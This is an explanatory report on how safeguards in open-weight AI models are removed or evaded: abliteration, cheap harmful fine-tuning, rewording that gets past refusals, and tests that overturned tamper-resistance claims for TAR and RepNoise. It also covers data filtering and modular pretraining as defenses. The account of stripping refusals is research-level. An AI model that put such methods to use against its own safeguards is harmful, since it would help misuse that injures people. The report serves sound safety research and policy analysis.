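Watermarks are hidden marks that help people recognize AI-generated text or images. The provider of a hosted model can add one to everything the model produces. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that people who run a model themselves can skip this step, and can also remove or evade a mark built into the weights. A watermark can still identify material from people who didn't remove it. But a fact-checker can conclude almost nothing from a missing watermark, because the people behind a disinformation campaign have the best reason to remove theirs.

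A licence is a legal condition, so altering the weights doesn't remove it, but users can ignore it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 52 web services that ran on "uncensored" models, which lack effective safeguards. Of these, 25 were using at least one model commercially in breach of its licence. One had renamed its models, apparently to hide where they came from. A licence can restrain a large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

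Monitoring and shutdown depend entirely on whoever runs the copy. The original developer can't see the requests, so it can't notice a pattern of abuse or trace an attack back to a user. A company that modifies the model may also replace the developer's limits with its own. On August 31, 2026, a startup called Abliteration launched a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, without the original refusals. The startup aimed it at work such as offensive cybersecurity, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The modified version still won't produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm.

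If a company retrains one of the largest models and runs it for its customers, the customers don't need a lot of computing power or expertise to misuse it. This weakens a reassuring argument from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai. They expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

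### How well the removal works

In 2023 Qi and colleagues used ten harmful examples to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let its customers adapt. This cost less than $0.20 and made the model willing to follow nearly any harmful instruction. The method also worked on Llama 2, whose weights are public. Ten other examples with no openly harmful content had much the same effect, so a company can't solve the problem just by checking its customers' training data for dangerous text. To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 330 instructions that Meta's or OpenAI's rules prohibited and had GPT-4 grade the models' answers.

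Removing safeguards from larger models did not cost much more. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) cites a team that stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

By 2026, removing safeguards no longer took much skill either. The Financial Times, working with the AI security company Alice, removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, it reported in May. The altered model stated the lethal dose of ricin, which the original had refused to do. Reference books print such facts about well-known poisons, so the answer shows that the refusal was gone but not that the model could help someone make a weapon. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details, which is closer to practical help.

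*Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports that Alice had already run a larger test of its own, altering six models and giving them 110 prompts about weapons, malware, phishing, child exploitation and extremism. The altered models answered between 96% and 100% of the prompts. Nvidia's Nemotron went from refusing every prompt to answering every one, and stronger initial safety training didn't seem to help any of the six. Alice has a commercial interest in alarming results, and a high response rate doesn't show that the answers were correct.

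The most careful test is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Waterloo, the research group FAR.AI and several partners. It tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, two of which were ordinary retraining on harmless data. For each combination of model and tampering method, the researchers tried 40 variants of the method to find the most damaging one. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

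The researchers also required each altered model to keep at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, so a model that began at 45% had to stay at 40.5% or above. The condition matters because it is easy to make a model compliant by ruining its abilities. When the researchers dropped it, one model's general score fell from 59% to 18%, which would make the model much less useful to a criminal even if it agreed to every request.

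Even with the condition, at least one kind of tampering pushed every model above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Five of the 21 models had extra training meant to resist tampering, but that training mostly failed.

The study's main weakness is that all 21 models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. In preliminary tests, two larger models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93, so their size didn't protect them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 40 times as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter model. There's no obvious reason its refusals would be harder to remove, but the computing would cost more.

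In the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026), researcher Sirisha Rambhatla warned that a capable model without guardrails could do harm on a scale no single person could manage by hand. That worry is reasonable even for small models when the harm depends on volume, as with scam emails. For weapons, the model's knowledge matters much more, and small models have less of it.

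### Safeguards can wear off by accident

People often fine-tune a model for reasons unrelated to its refusals, such as getting it to summarize medical notes or write in a particular style. Qi and colleagues found that training on common, harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, though less than deliberate attacks did. Hossain and colleagues found the same in newer models three years later.

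Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget some of its earlier training as it learns something new, or training it to be more helpful may conflict with its training to refuse.

A developer who fine-tunes a model into a study assistant for high school students may trust the original model's safety tests, even though fine-tuning has changed the model since then. Users could get harmful answers from a product that nobody meant to make less safe. The best precaution is to repeat the safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, but the original developer can't do this for everyone who downloads the model.

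In the older cases, people usually removed limits on purpose. Nvidia's leaked driver was an exception, but that was a single mistake by the manufacturer. With open-weight models, thousands of well-meaning people can each remove safeguards by accident. This matters most for everyday harms, where the usage test applies.

### How many altered models there are

Most public copies of altered models are on Hugging Face. A popular way to make them is "abliteration", which removes refusals by changing the weights directly, without further training. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), a report from the US broadcaster NPR, counted over 6,000 abliterated models on the site at the end of May 2026. In November, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reported that a slightly broader group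 of models had passed 6,500 by July.

| Date of count | Source | What it includes | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | WYSU | Abliterated models | About 600 |
| July 2025 | Lin and colleagues | "Uncensored" text models, including some that never had safeguards | 11,598 |
| September 2025 | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Text models whose names or descriptions suggest weakened safeguards | 8,608 |
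| May 2026 | WYSU | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| July 2026 | Stokel-Walker | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or similar | Over 6,500 |

These figures don't form a single series. The total seems to fall after 2025 only because the later counts used narrower definitions. The two WYSU figures, which are the most comparable, show a tenfold rise in about two years.

Lin and colleagues' count of 11,598 models is the largest, but it also uses the loosest criteria. It includes 8,647 compressed versions of other models, leaving about 2,950 others. Its most popular entry, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had nearly 20 million downloads but never had any safeguards to remove.

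Downloads give some idea of demand. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found 43.1 million downloads for its 8,608 entries, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One person can account for several downloads, since someone who runs a model on a new rented server may have to download it again. Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads between them, but this is his own count.

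The labels are mostly accurate. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 of the altered models with 50 unsafe requests, and they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered models.

Refusals therefore clearly fail the availability test, because anyone can download a capable model without them. They may do much better on the usage test. Hugging Face hosted over two million models in September 2025, so the altered ones made up about 0.4% of the total. Most people seem to use the version that the developer released, much as most people once used the export version of Netscape. (Hugging Face removed one altered model marketed for cyberattacks, but thousands of others remained.)

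Many people want unrestricted models for harmless reasons. Safeguards sometimes block legitimate questions about medicine or computer security, and police may want to simulate a terrorist's planning. Weidmann objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and he argues that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. Like the hobbyists who wanted to run Linux on game consoles, people with no criminal aims do the skilled work of removing the restrictions, and criminals can use the results.

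### What people are known to do with them

Finding out what people do with altered models is much harder than counting the models. WYSU describes the evidence of misuse as anecdotal. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for attacking a building. On a cybercrime forum, one user recommended Weidmann's tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. Neither report shows that an attack or a scam followed.

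Lin and colleagues did the most systematic search, using data from 2025. Of the 52 web services they found running on uncensored models, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. They also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. Twenty advertised services, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up a private alternative.

Their paper treats all sexual role-play and storytelling services as cybercrime, which is too broad, because some of that is fiction for adults. But one role-play service with more than 14,000 active users has reportedly offered prompts associated with child sexual abuse. On GitHub, the researchers found 229 programs built on uncensored models and judged only 14 of them to have a malicious purpose.

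There is good evidence that businesses sell access to uncensored models and that criminals are interested in them. Neither WYSU nor Lin and colleagues describe a major attack that would have failed without an uncensored model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful criminal can run a model on a private computer without leaving any record with the developer. The models available in 2025 were also weaker than today's, so the lack of documented disasters with them is weak evidence about what people could do with future models.

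### Hosted models can be tricked too

Supporters of open weights can reply, correctly, that keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent misuse. Users have got past the refusals of hosted chatbots by rewording their requests, even as poems, and WYSU notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence. A hosted model's refusals block its abilities in the same way as an open model's, and Qi and colleagues' cheapest attack was on a hosted model.

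The provider of a hosted model can still patch it, ban users or withdraw it. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, so the company had a chance to respond. Meta could not repair the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

Suppose each attempt to trick a hosted model has a 10% chance of working, and the provider closes an account after five suspicious requests. A user's chance of success before losing the account is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. That is far from safe, and the user may be able to open another account. But each attempt risks discovery, and the provider may later block a trick that works. Someone with an open-weight model altered to remove its safeguards doesn't need a trick, can ask as many questions as they like, and can keep using the model indefinitely.

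These advantages help only if the provider uses them. A company that never looks at how people use its model gets little benefit from being able to close accounts. Even when companies do monitor use, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers get past safeguards at a high rate.

Open-weight models can also make hosted ones easier to misuse. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar hosted models without testing those models directly, which would be easier to notice. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* describes a team that showed how to write basic ransomware with an uncensored model and then improve it with a stronger model that still had its safeguards. The stronger model's provider would see only the second step, which might look like ordinary programming.

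## Can training make safeguards that withstand further training?

Nobody can stop people from fine-tuning a model they have downloaded, so researchers have tried to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning. The dozens of methods they have proposed have so far mostly delayed attackers, often only briefly.

An attacker needs a model that will answer harmful requests and is still capable enough for the answers to be useful, so a defense can succeed by preventing either. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, call these two approaches anchoring and self-destruction. An anchored model resists learning harmful behavior, while a self-destructing model can learn it but loses its general abilities in the process. The attacker might then end up with a model that complies with requests for malware but can't write working code.

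### How TAR rehearses an attack

The best-known anchoring method is Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, mainly used it to block knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking in Meta's Llama 3 8B. It works in five steps:

1. Install an ordinary safeguard. The researchers train the model so that text on the dangerous subject produces random-looking activity inside it, which ruins its answers on that subject.
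2. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how well the attacked version predicts other dangerous text, at several points during the attack.
4. Go back to the weights from before the attack and adjust them so that the same attack would achieve less.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 750 times in all, with varied attacks.

In symbols, the training looks for weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

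λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is a penalty that is low when the attacked model is still useless on the dangerous subject, and E means the average over the simulated attacks. L_retain protects the model's other abilities. It adds up the model's errors in predicting harmless text and how far its internal activity on that text has drifted since step 1. The two λs set how much each term counts.

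For L_TR, the researchers used entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next word. Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible word the same chance. With 100,000 possible words, the right one then gets only 0.001%. TAR rewards high entropy in the attacked model. The researchers also tried rewarding large prediction errors, as an earlier method had, but this hindered the simulated attack only in its first steps, and it soon recovered. With entropy, the attack eventually failed from start to finish.

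In step 4, TAR finds the change that would improve the attacked version and applies it to the original weights. This is a shortcut, because working out exactly how each starting weight affects the result of an attack would take far too much computation.

The table shows the biosecurity results from the revised paper. The scores are for multiple-choice questions, on which guessing gets 25%. The third column averages scores across 26 real attacks, most of them 500 steps long. LLMU and RMU are unlearning methods.

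| Method | Dangerous biology, before attack | Dangerous biology, after attack | General knowledge, before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| LLMU | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR withstood attacks far better than the unlearning methods, but it reduced the model's general knowledge much more. Lowering λ_TR from 4 to 1 raised general knowledge to 62.5% and the score on dangerous biology after an attack to 39.9%. The researchers could also patch known weaknesses, though only before release. Adding one kind of attack to the rehearsals cut that attack's score from 58.7% to 29.7%.

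### Other ways to prepare for an attack

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defenses, TAR among them, and found four basic designs:

- Some defenses, such as Vaccine and VAA, train the model to stay safe when something slightly disturbs its weights or internal activity.
- RepNoise, from *Representation Noising* (2024), pushes the activity that harmful requests produce toward random noise, so that an attacker has less to build on.
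- Others rehearse an attack, as TAR does. Booster simulates a single step and penalizes the attacker's progress. CTRAP also simulates one step, but it trains the attacked model to answer ordinary conversation with an error message, which is a form of self-destruction.
- SEAM and SDD tie harmful learning to damage without simulating an attack. SEAM, for example, arranges the weights so that changes that improve harmful answers make ordinary ones worse.

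All four designs prepare the model for an attacker who makes only small changes or stops after a few steps, but a real attacker can keep going.

### How small changes in testing overturned the claims

The first version of the TAR paper claimed, after tests with 28 attacks, that its safeguard resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran three of these attacks five times each, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training examples. Each attack's best run raised the model's score on the biology questions above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

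They also found that TAR stopped some attacks because the first few training steps produced huge changes to the weights, which probably wrecked the model before it could learn anything. An attacker who started more gently avoided this and recovered most of the knowledge every time.

Averaging made another weakness easy to miss. LoRA is a very common kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and takes little compute. It largely broke TAR, but only two of the 28 attacks used it. If 26 attacks leave a score at 25% and two raise it to 60%, the average is 27.5%, which looks like a near-perfect defense even though a real attacker would use LoRA.

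An early TAR model failed even without an attack. It scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard test format, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues used Llama's ordinary chat format. Tamirisa and colleagues found that dangerous text was in the data meant to preserve harmless abilities, so they trained a new version. This fixed the flaw, but the new model often gave garbled answers to innocent questions, such as what microbiology is. It scored 4.8% on grade-school math problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model.

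RepNoise had similar trouble. Its original test always used the training examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, some runs left the model about as harmful as an undefended one. The original paper, *Representation Noising*, had reported that results depended heavily on the random seed, and they still varied widely in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026). Under the same attack, RepNoise's harmfulness scores for three seeds were about 16, 44 and 37, so a test using only the first seed would have made the method look much more effective.

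Tamirisa and colleagues accepted the finding about TAR. They confirmed that its resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the examples, and traced their earlier results partly to a software bug that made the tests use the same orders used in training. In their revised paper, they claim resistance for about 500 steps.

### Why unlearning mostly hides knowledge

RepNoise and the first step of TAR were both supposed to remove harmful information from the model. Qi and colleagues proposed testing this by training the model on material that doesn't contain the information. If the information is really gone, that training can't bring it back.

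Training on just a hundred harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. TAR's model regained most of its score on dangerous biology after training on text that the method was meant to leave alone. But when Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR's model on economics, its biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Their learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, was a tenth of the one Qi and colleagues used. The knowledge may therefore still be in the model, hidden until stronger fine-tuning uncovers it.

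Unlearning probably works this way because the training only penalizes a model for showing what it knows. Suppressing an answer is likely to take a much smaller change than erasing it from billions of weights. It's a bit like a library that throws out the catalog cards for certain books but leaves the books on the shelves. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the leading unlearning methods within dozens of steps. (Leaving the material out of pretraining avoids this problem, because the model never learns it.)

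If the knowledge is still in the model, an attacker may not need to fine-tune it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried well-known ways of getting past refusals on models defended against fine-tuning. The share of successful attacks rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### What happened when the attacker kept training

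Qi and colleagues had varied the details of the attack, whereas Zloczower and colleagues kept those fixed and tested what happens if the attacker trains for longer. They built six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and an unlearning method) into four models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, then attacked every combination at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run went through 9,000 harmful questions and answers three times, and the researchers measured the model at 21 points during training.

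They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, in which a second AI model grades each answer from 1 to 5 by how useful it is for the harmful request. The grades correspond to scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the grading model splits its probability equally between 3 and 4, the answer scores 0.625. A model's score is its average over 1,000 harmful requests that weren't in the attack's training data.

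In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372, or about one and a half grades. With Vaccine on Llama 2, at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while the model's score on a general ability test improved from 0.451 to 0.537. On Llama 3.1 at that rate, the defenses made practically no difference by the end of training, when the six defended models had harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one scored 0.528.

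VAA on a model called Zephyr was the one combination that held, never scoring above 0.069 at any learning rate. But its ability score before the attack was only 0.425, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, so the protection would have made the model much less capable for honest users.

In some other runs, the model became more harmful only as it became less capable. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness reached 0.363 and then fell back to 0.241, while ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly the score from guessing, so the attacker ended up with very little. CTRAP is designed to make an attacked model collapse, but on Zephyr harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, so the attacker still had a usable model.

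The headline result is a little weaker than it sounds, because the smallest of the 72 rises in harmfulness was only 0.022. More worryingly, in most runs harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so many of the defenses didn't even delay it much. The experiment was also limited, since each run used one random seed, all runs used the same attack data, and neither TAR nor RepNoise was among the six defenses. Nobody knows whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack.

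### Is a delay worth having?

A defense that only slows attackers down can still stop those who aren't trying very hard. It may also keep people who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose from accidentally weakening its refusals. Hossain and colleagues tested this with a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. With tuned settings, Booster cut harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3, but only to 0.41 on Llama 3. Against a full-strength attack, every version of the two defenses they tuned ended with harmfulness of 0.82 or higher.

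The case for delay is much weaker if the user wants the safeguards gone. Even if a defense raised the cost of removing them from $20 to $2,000, one person could pay that and post the altered weights, which casual users could then download without facing the defense. Spread over 10,000 users, the $2,000 comes to 20 cents each.

A long enough delay could still matter. Gemma 4's refusals were removed in 90 minutes. If a defense had made that take a hundred times longer, it would have held for only about six days, and people may use the model for years.

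The training that provides this delay also weakens the model for everyone who uses it. TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three dangerous subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that honest users could also ruin their own models if their fine-tuning data included a little of the forbidden material. A vaccine laboratory, for example, might find it hard to keep such material out of its data.

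So a defense that takes little effort to add is probably worth including to prevent accidents, as long as nobody treats it as a reason to release a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. Tamirisa and colleagues don't claim more than this for TAR. They describe it as a supplement to other measures and say that attackers can eventually get around it.

### What a durable defense would have to show

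Qi and colleagues point to the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is unbreakable. A developer could make the same kind of claim about a model by saying which attacks it resists and for how long.

To back up the claim, testers would need to repeat each attack with several random seeds and report the worst result as well as the average. They would also have to keep training until more steps made no difference. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring ability alongside harmfulness and running the same attack on an undefended model for comparison. People who have studied how the defense works should design at least some of the attacks, since that is how Qi and colleagues found TAR's weakness.

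The tests also have to cover attacks other than fine-tuning. Attackers can reword their requests, edit the weights directly or interfere with the model's internal activity as it runs. *INSEP* (2026) proposes a defense against direct edits that remove refusals. It notes that researchers had tested each earlier defense of this kind against at most one such attack.

Few developers do anything like this. By 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harm.

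Even a well-tested defense can protect a model only up to a point, because an attacker can train a new model without safeguards if removing them becomes too expensive. A reasonable goal would be to make removal require a noticeable fraction of the computing needed to train the model. For gpt-oss-120b, 1% of the original computing would be 21,000 chip-hours. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defenses confirmed by outside testers resist several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

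## Is it safer to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model?

Safeguards that hide a model's knowledge have mostly failed against fine-tuning, so some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out by removing texts about it before training, a method called data filtering. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject. Filtering is safer, at least for specialized scientific knowledge, but the teaching still takes little extra computing. Most of the attacker's effort probably goes into finding the right texts.

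### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch with and without texts on dangerous biology. They started from 24,453 scientific papers that showed what to remove, and built a filter with two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model had drawn up from the example papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. About 92% of documents passed this way, so the cheap first stage handled most of the work.
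2. A small AI classifier read the remaining documents and judged whether each was really about the dangerous subject. A history of medicine that mentions several pathogens might survive this stage.

The "strong" version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught. That was 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. The "weak" version used the classifier on that final set and removed 4.96% of it. Even using both stages throughout took less than 1% as much computing as training.

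In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The classifier caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested them with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them.

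| Model | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing gets about 25%, so the filtered models' scores on the harder version of the test show almost no knowledge of the subject. Filtering barely reduced their general knowledge. But the unfiltered model was already weak, and the researchers stopped training it once it reached 50% on the original questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the same filter would work on a model that learns far more from each document.

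### What the filtered models withstood

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the example papers. They went through the papers twice, totaling 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models were still resistant at the end, after more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best earlier safeguards had withstood.

The filtered models also held up when the researchers fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous text. A developer who adapts a filtered model for a harmless purpose is therefore much less likely to bring back the dangerous knowledge by accident.

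O'Brien and colleagues tried to go further by teaching the models false biology. They had an AI model rewrite the example papers to include errors, then mixed the altered papers into the training data. This added almost nothing to the protection and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

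A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. They point out that a person who can look up the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may not add much. That is a good argument when the question is about a single fact, but it is weaker if a model can combine dozens of papers and explain them to someone who couldn't have followed them alone.

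Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped here, because the model then mostly failed to use the abstracts. But none of the defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

### What the attack costs

A common rule for estimating the computing that training requires is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to learn from the error. For the attack on the filtered models, this gives

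6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion such operations a second, so at 40% efficiency, one chip would finish the attack in about nine hours. That would cost under $20 at $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its H800s. The attack actually took O'Brien and colleagues about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost around $70 at the same price.

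The original training used 550 billion tokens, so the attack took about 1/1,800 as much computing. The developer had already done most of the work toward a dangerous model before releasing it, just as the maker of reactor fuel does most of the work toward a dangerous product before shipping the fuel.

These figures are for an attack that the models resisted, so a successful one would cost more, though nobody knows how much. Running the attack ten times as long would still cost only about $700, and the researchers concede that anyone who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly manage thousands. The cost rises in proportion to the model's size, so attacking a model with a hundred times as many parameters would cost about $7,000 with the same texts.

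The sum also excludes the cost of the texts. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues think a good dataset for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to get than these papers, and the attacker would need someone who could recognize mistakes in it. An attacker may also have to pay for several failed runs.

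Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is a big improvement on training the model to refuse, because Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than 20 cents. But if the first attacker to add the knowledge back posts the dataset or the retrained weights, others can reuse them.

### Can a model quickly learn what it never knew?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model with no knowledge of a subject doesn't always need a long time to learn it.

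One of their examples is a model with a single weight, a. Its input is either 1 or −1, the right answer is always the same as the input, and the model answers by multiplying the input by a. If a is 0, the model always answers 0 and has no information about the task. Its error is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 therefore moves a from 0 to 1, and every answer from then on is right. The model could learn the task this quickly because its structure already suited it.

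They also challenged the results of *Deep Ignorance* directly. Different weights can produce exactly the same behavior, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12. But fine-tuning changes the individual weights, and the same change can affect each set differently. Adding 1 to the first number gives 3 × 6 = 18 and 4 × 4 = 16. The researchers rewrote the filtered model's weights without changing any of its answers, which takes very little computing, and then fine-tuned it on WMDP-Bio questions.

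| Model after fine-tuning | Questions it trained on | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with rewritten weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |

On the questions used for training, rewriting the weights eliminated the filter's entire advantage. Rosati and colleagues also made the unfiltered model look safer by rewriting its weights to slow its learning. Its score on the held-out questions then fell to 42.7%, lower than the filtered model's score as released.

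The experiment was small. Each result is the average of three runs with different random seeds, and each run lasted 293 steps, about 3% as long as the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. The filtered model still trailed by six points on the held-out questions, which are the better test of knowledge, but there were only 100 of them, so the gap could be chance. The researchers also used the full set of questions, including those that O'Brien and colleagues had dropped for being too easy to guess, so some of the improvement may have come from learning patterns in the test questions rather than biology.

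Rosati and colleagues conclude that the absence of information isn't enough to certify that a model will resist fine-tuning, but that filtering may still be useful. This seems right, and it means that testers should also attack versions of a model whose weights are written differently. At one point they also write that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is merely a product of how the weights happened to be written, which is too strong for this evidence. Fast learning still requires data, and even the model with one weight had to see an example with the right answer.

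### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A vaccine laboratory may need the virology that everyone else's copy lacks, and training a second large model just for the laboratory would be extremely expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose training a single model with removable parts. Their method is called GRAM, and it has four steps:

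1. Before training, the developer adds a small module to every layer of the network for each sensitive subject. In the main test, these subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the main part of its layer.
2. On ordinary text, the main weights learn as usual. Now and then the training program also switches on a random module, so that the main weights learn to work with or without it.
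3. On virology text, the model uses both its main weights and the virology module to make predictions. The module always learns from the result, but the main weights learn from it only part of the time (half the time in the main test).
4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module or leave it in place for trusted users.

In symbols, the output of each layer is

E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + m₄E₄(x) + m₅E₅(x)

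Here x is the layer's input, E₁ is the main part of the layer, and the other four Es are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, a single training run gives 2^4, or 16, possible versions of the model.

Roland and colleagues measure success with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.5 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did halfway through its training. They first tried GRAM on a tiny model trained on children's stories. Topics it was meant to keep had an average ratio of 0.95, compared with 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. When it was meant to forget stories about deadlines, the ratio for those stories was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a filtered model. The ratio doesn't fall to zero because stories about deadlines share a lot with other stories.

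The researchers then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. On the subjects GRAM was meant to remove, its models fell further behind ordinary ones as size increased, which is encouraging for using the method on much larger models.

That trend has some weaknesses. The ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, and Roland and colleagues caution that the bigger models were still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms. The bigger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but some of that improvement was to be expected, because the simulated attacker always had about 0.5 million tokens per subject, which is a smaller share of what the bigger models had read. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as much text. The researchers also did only one run at each of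 the two largest sizes, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model had an anomalous score on the virology it was supposed to keep.

Nobody yet knows how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out dangerous tasks. Anthropic, an AI company that collaborated on the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will.

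GRAM may have an advantage over filtering when the labels are incomplete. The researchers removed the labels from half of the training data, so a filter would have missed the unlabeled virology text. The ratio on forgotten subjects was 0.85 with filtering but only 0.60 with GRAM. Once a module starts to specialize in virology, it seems to also absorb most of what the model learns from unlabeled virology text.

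Shilov and colleagues had found the same effect with an earlier method, SGTM, which reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. Text labeled "dangerous" changes only the reserved weights, and the developer sets those to zero after training. In one test, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, but left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. The finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount.

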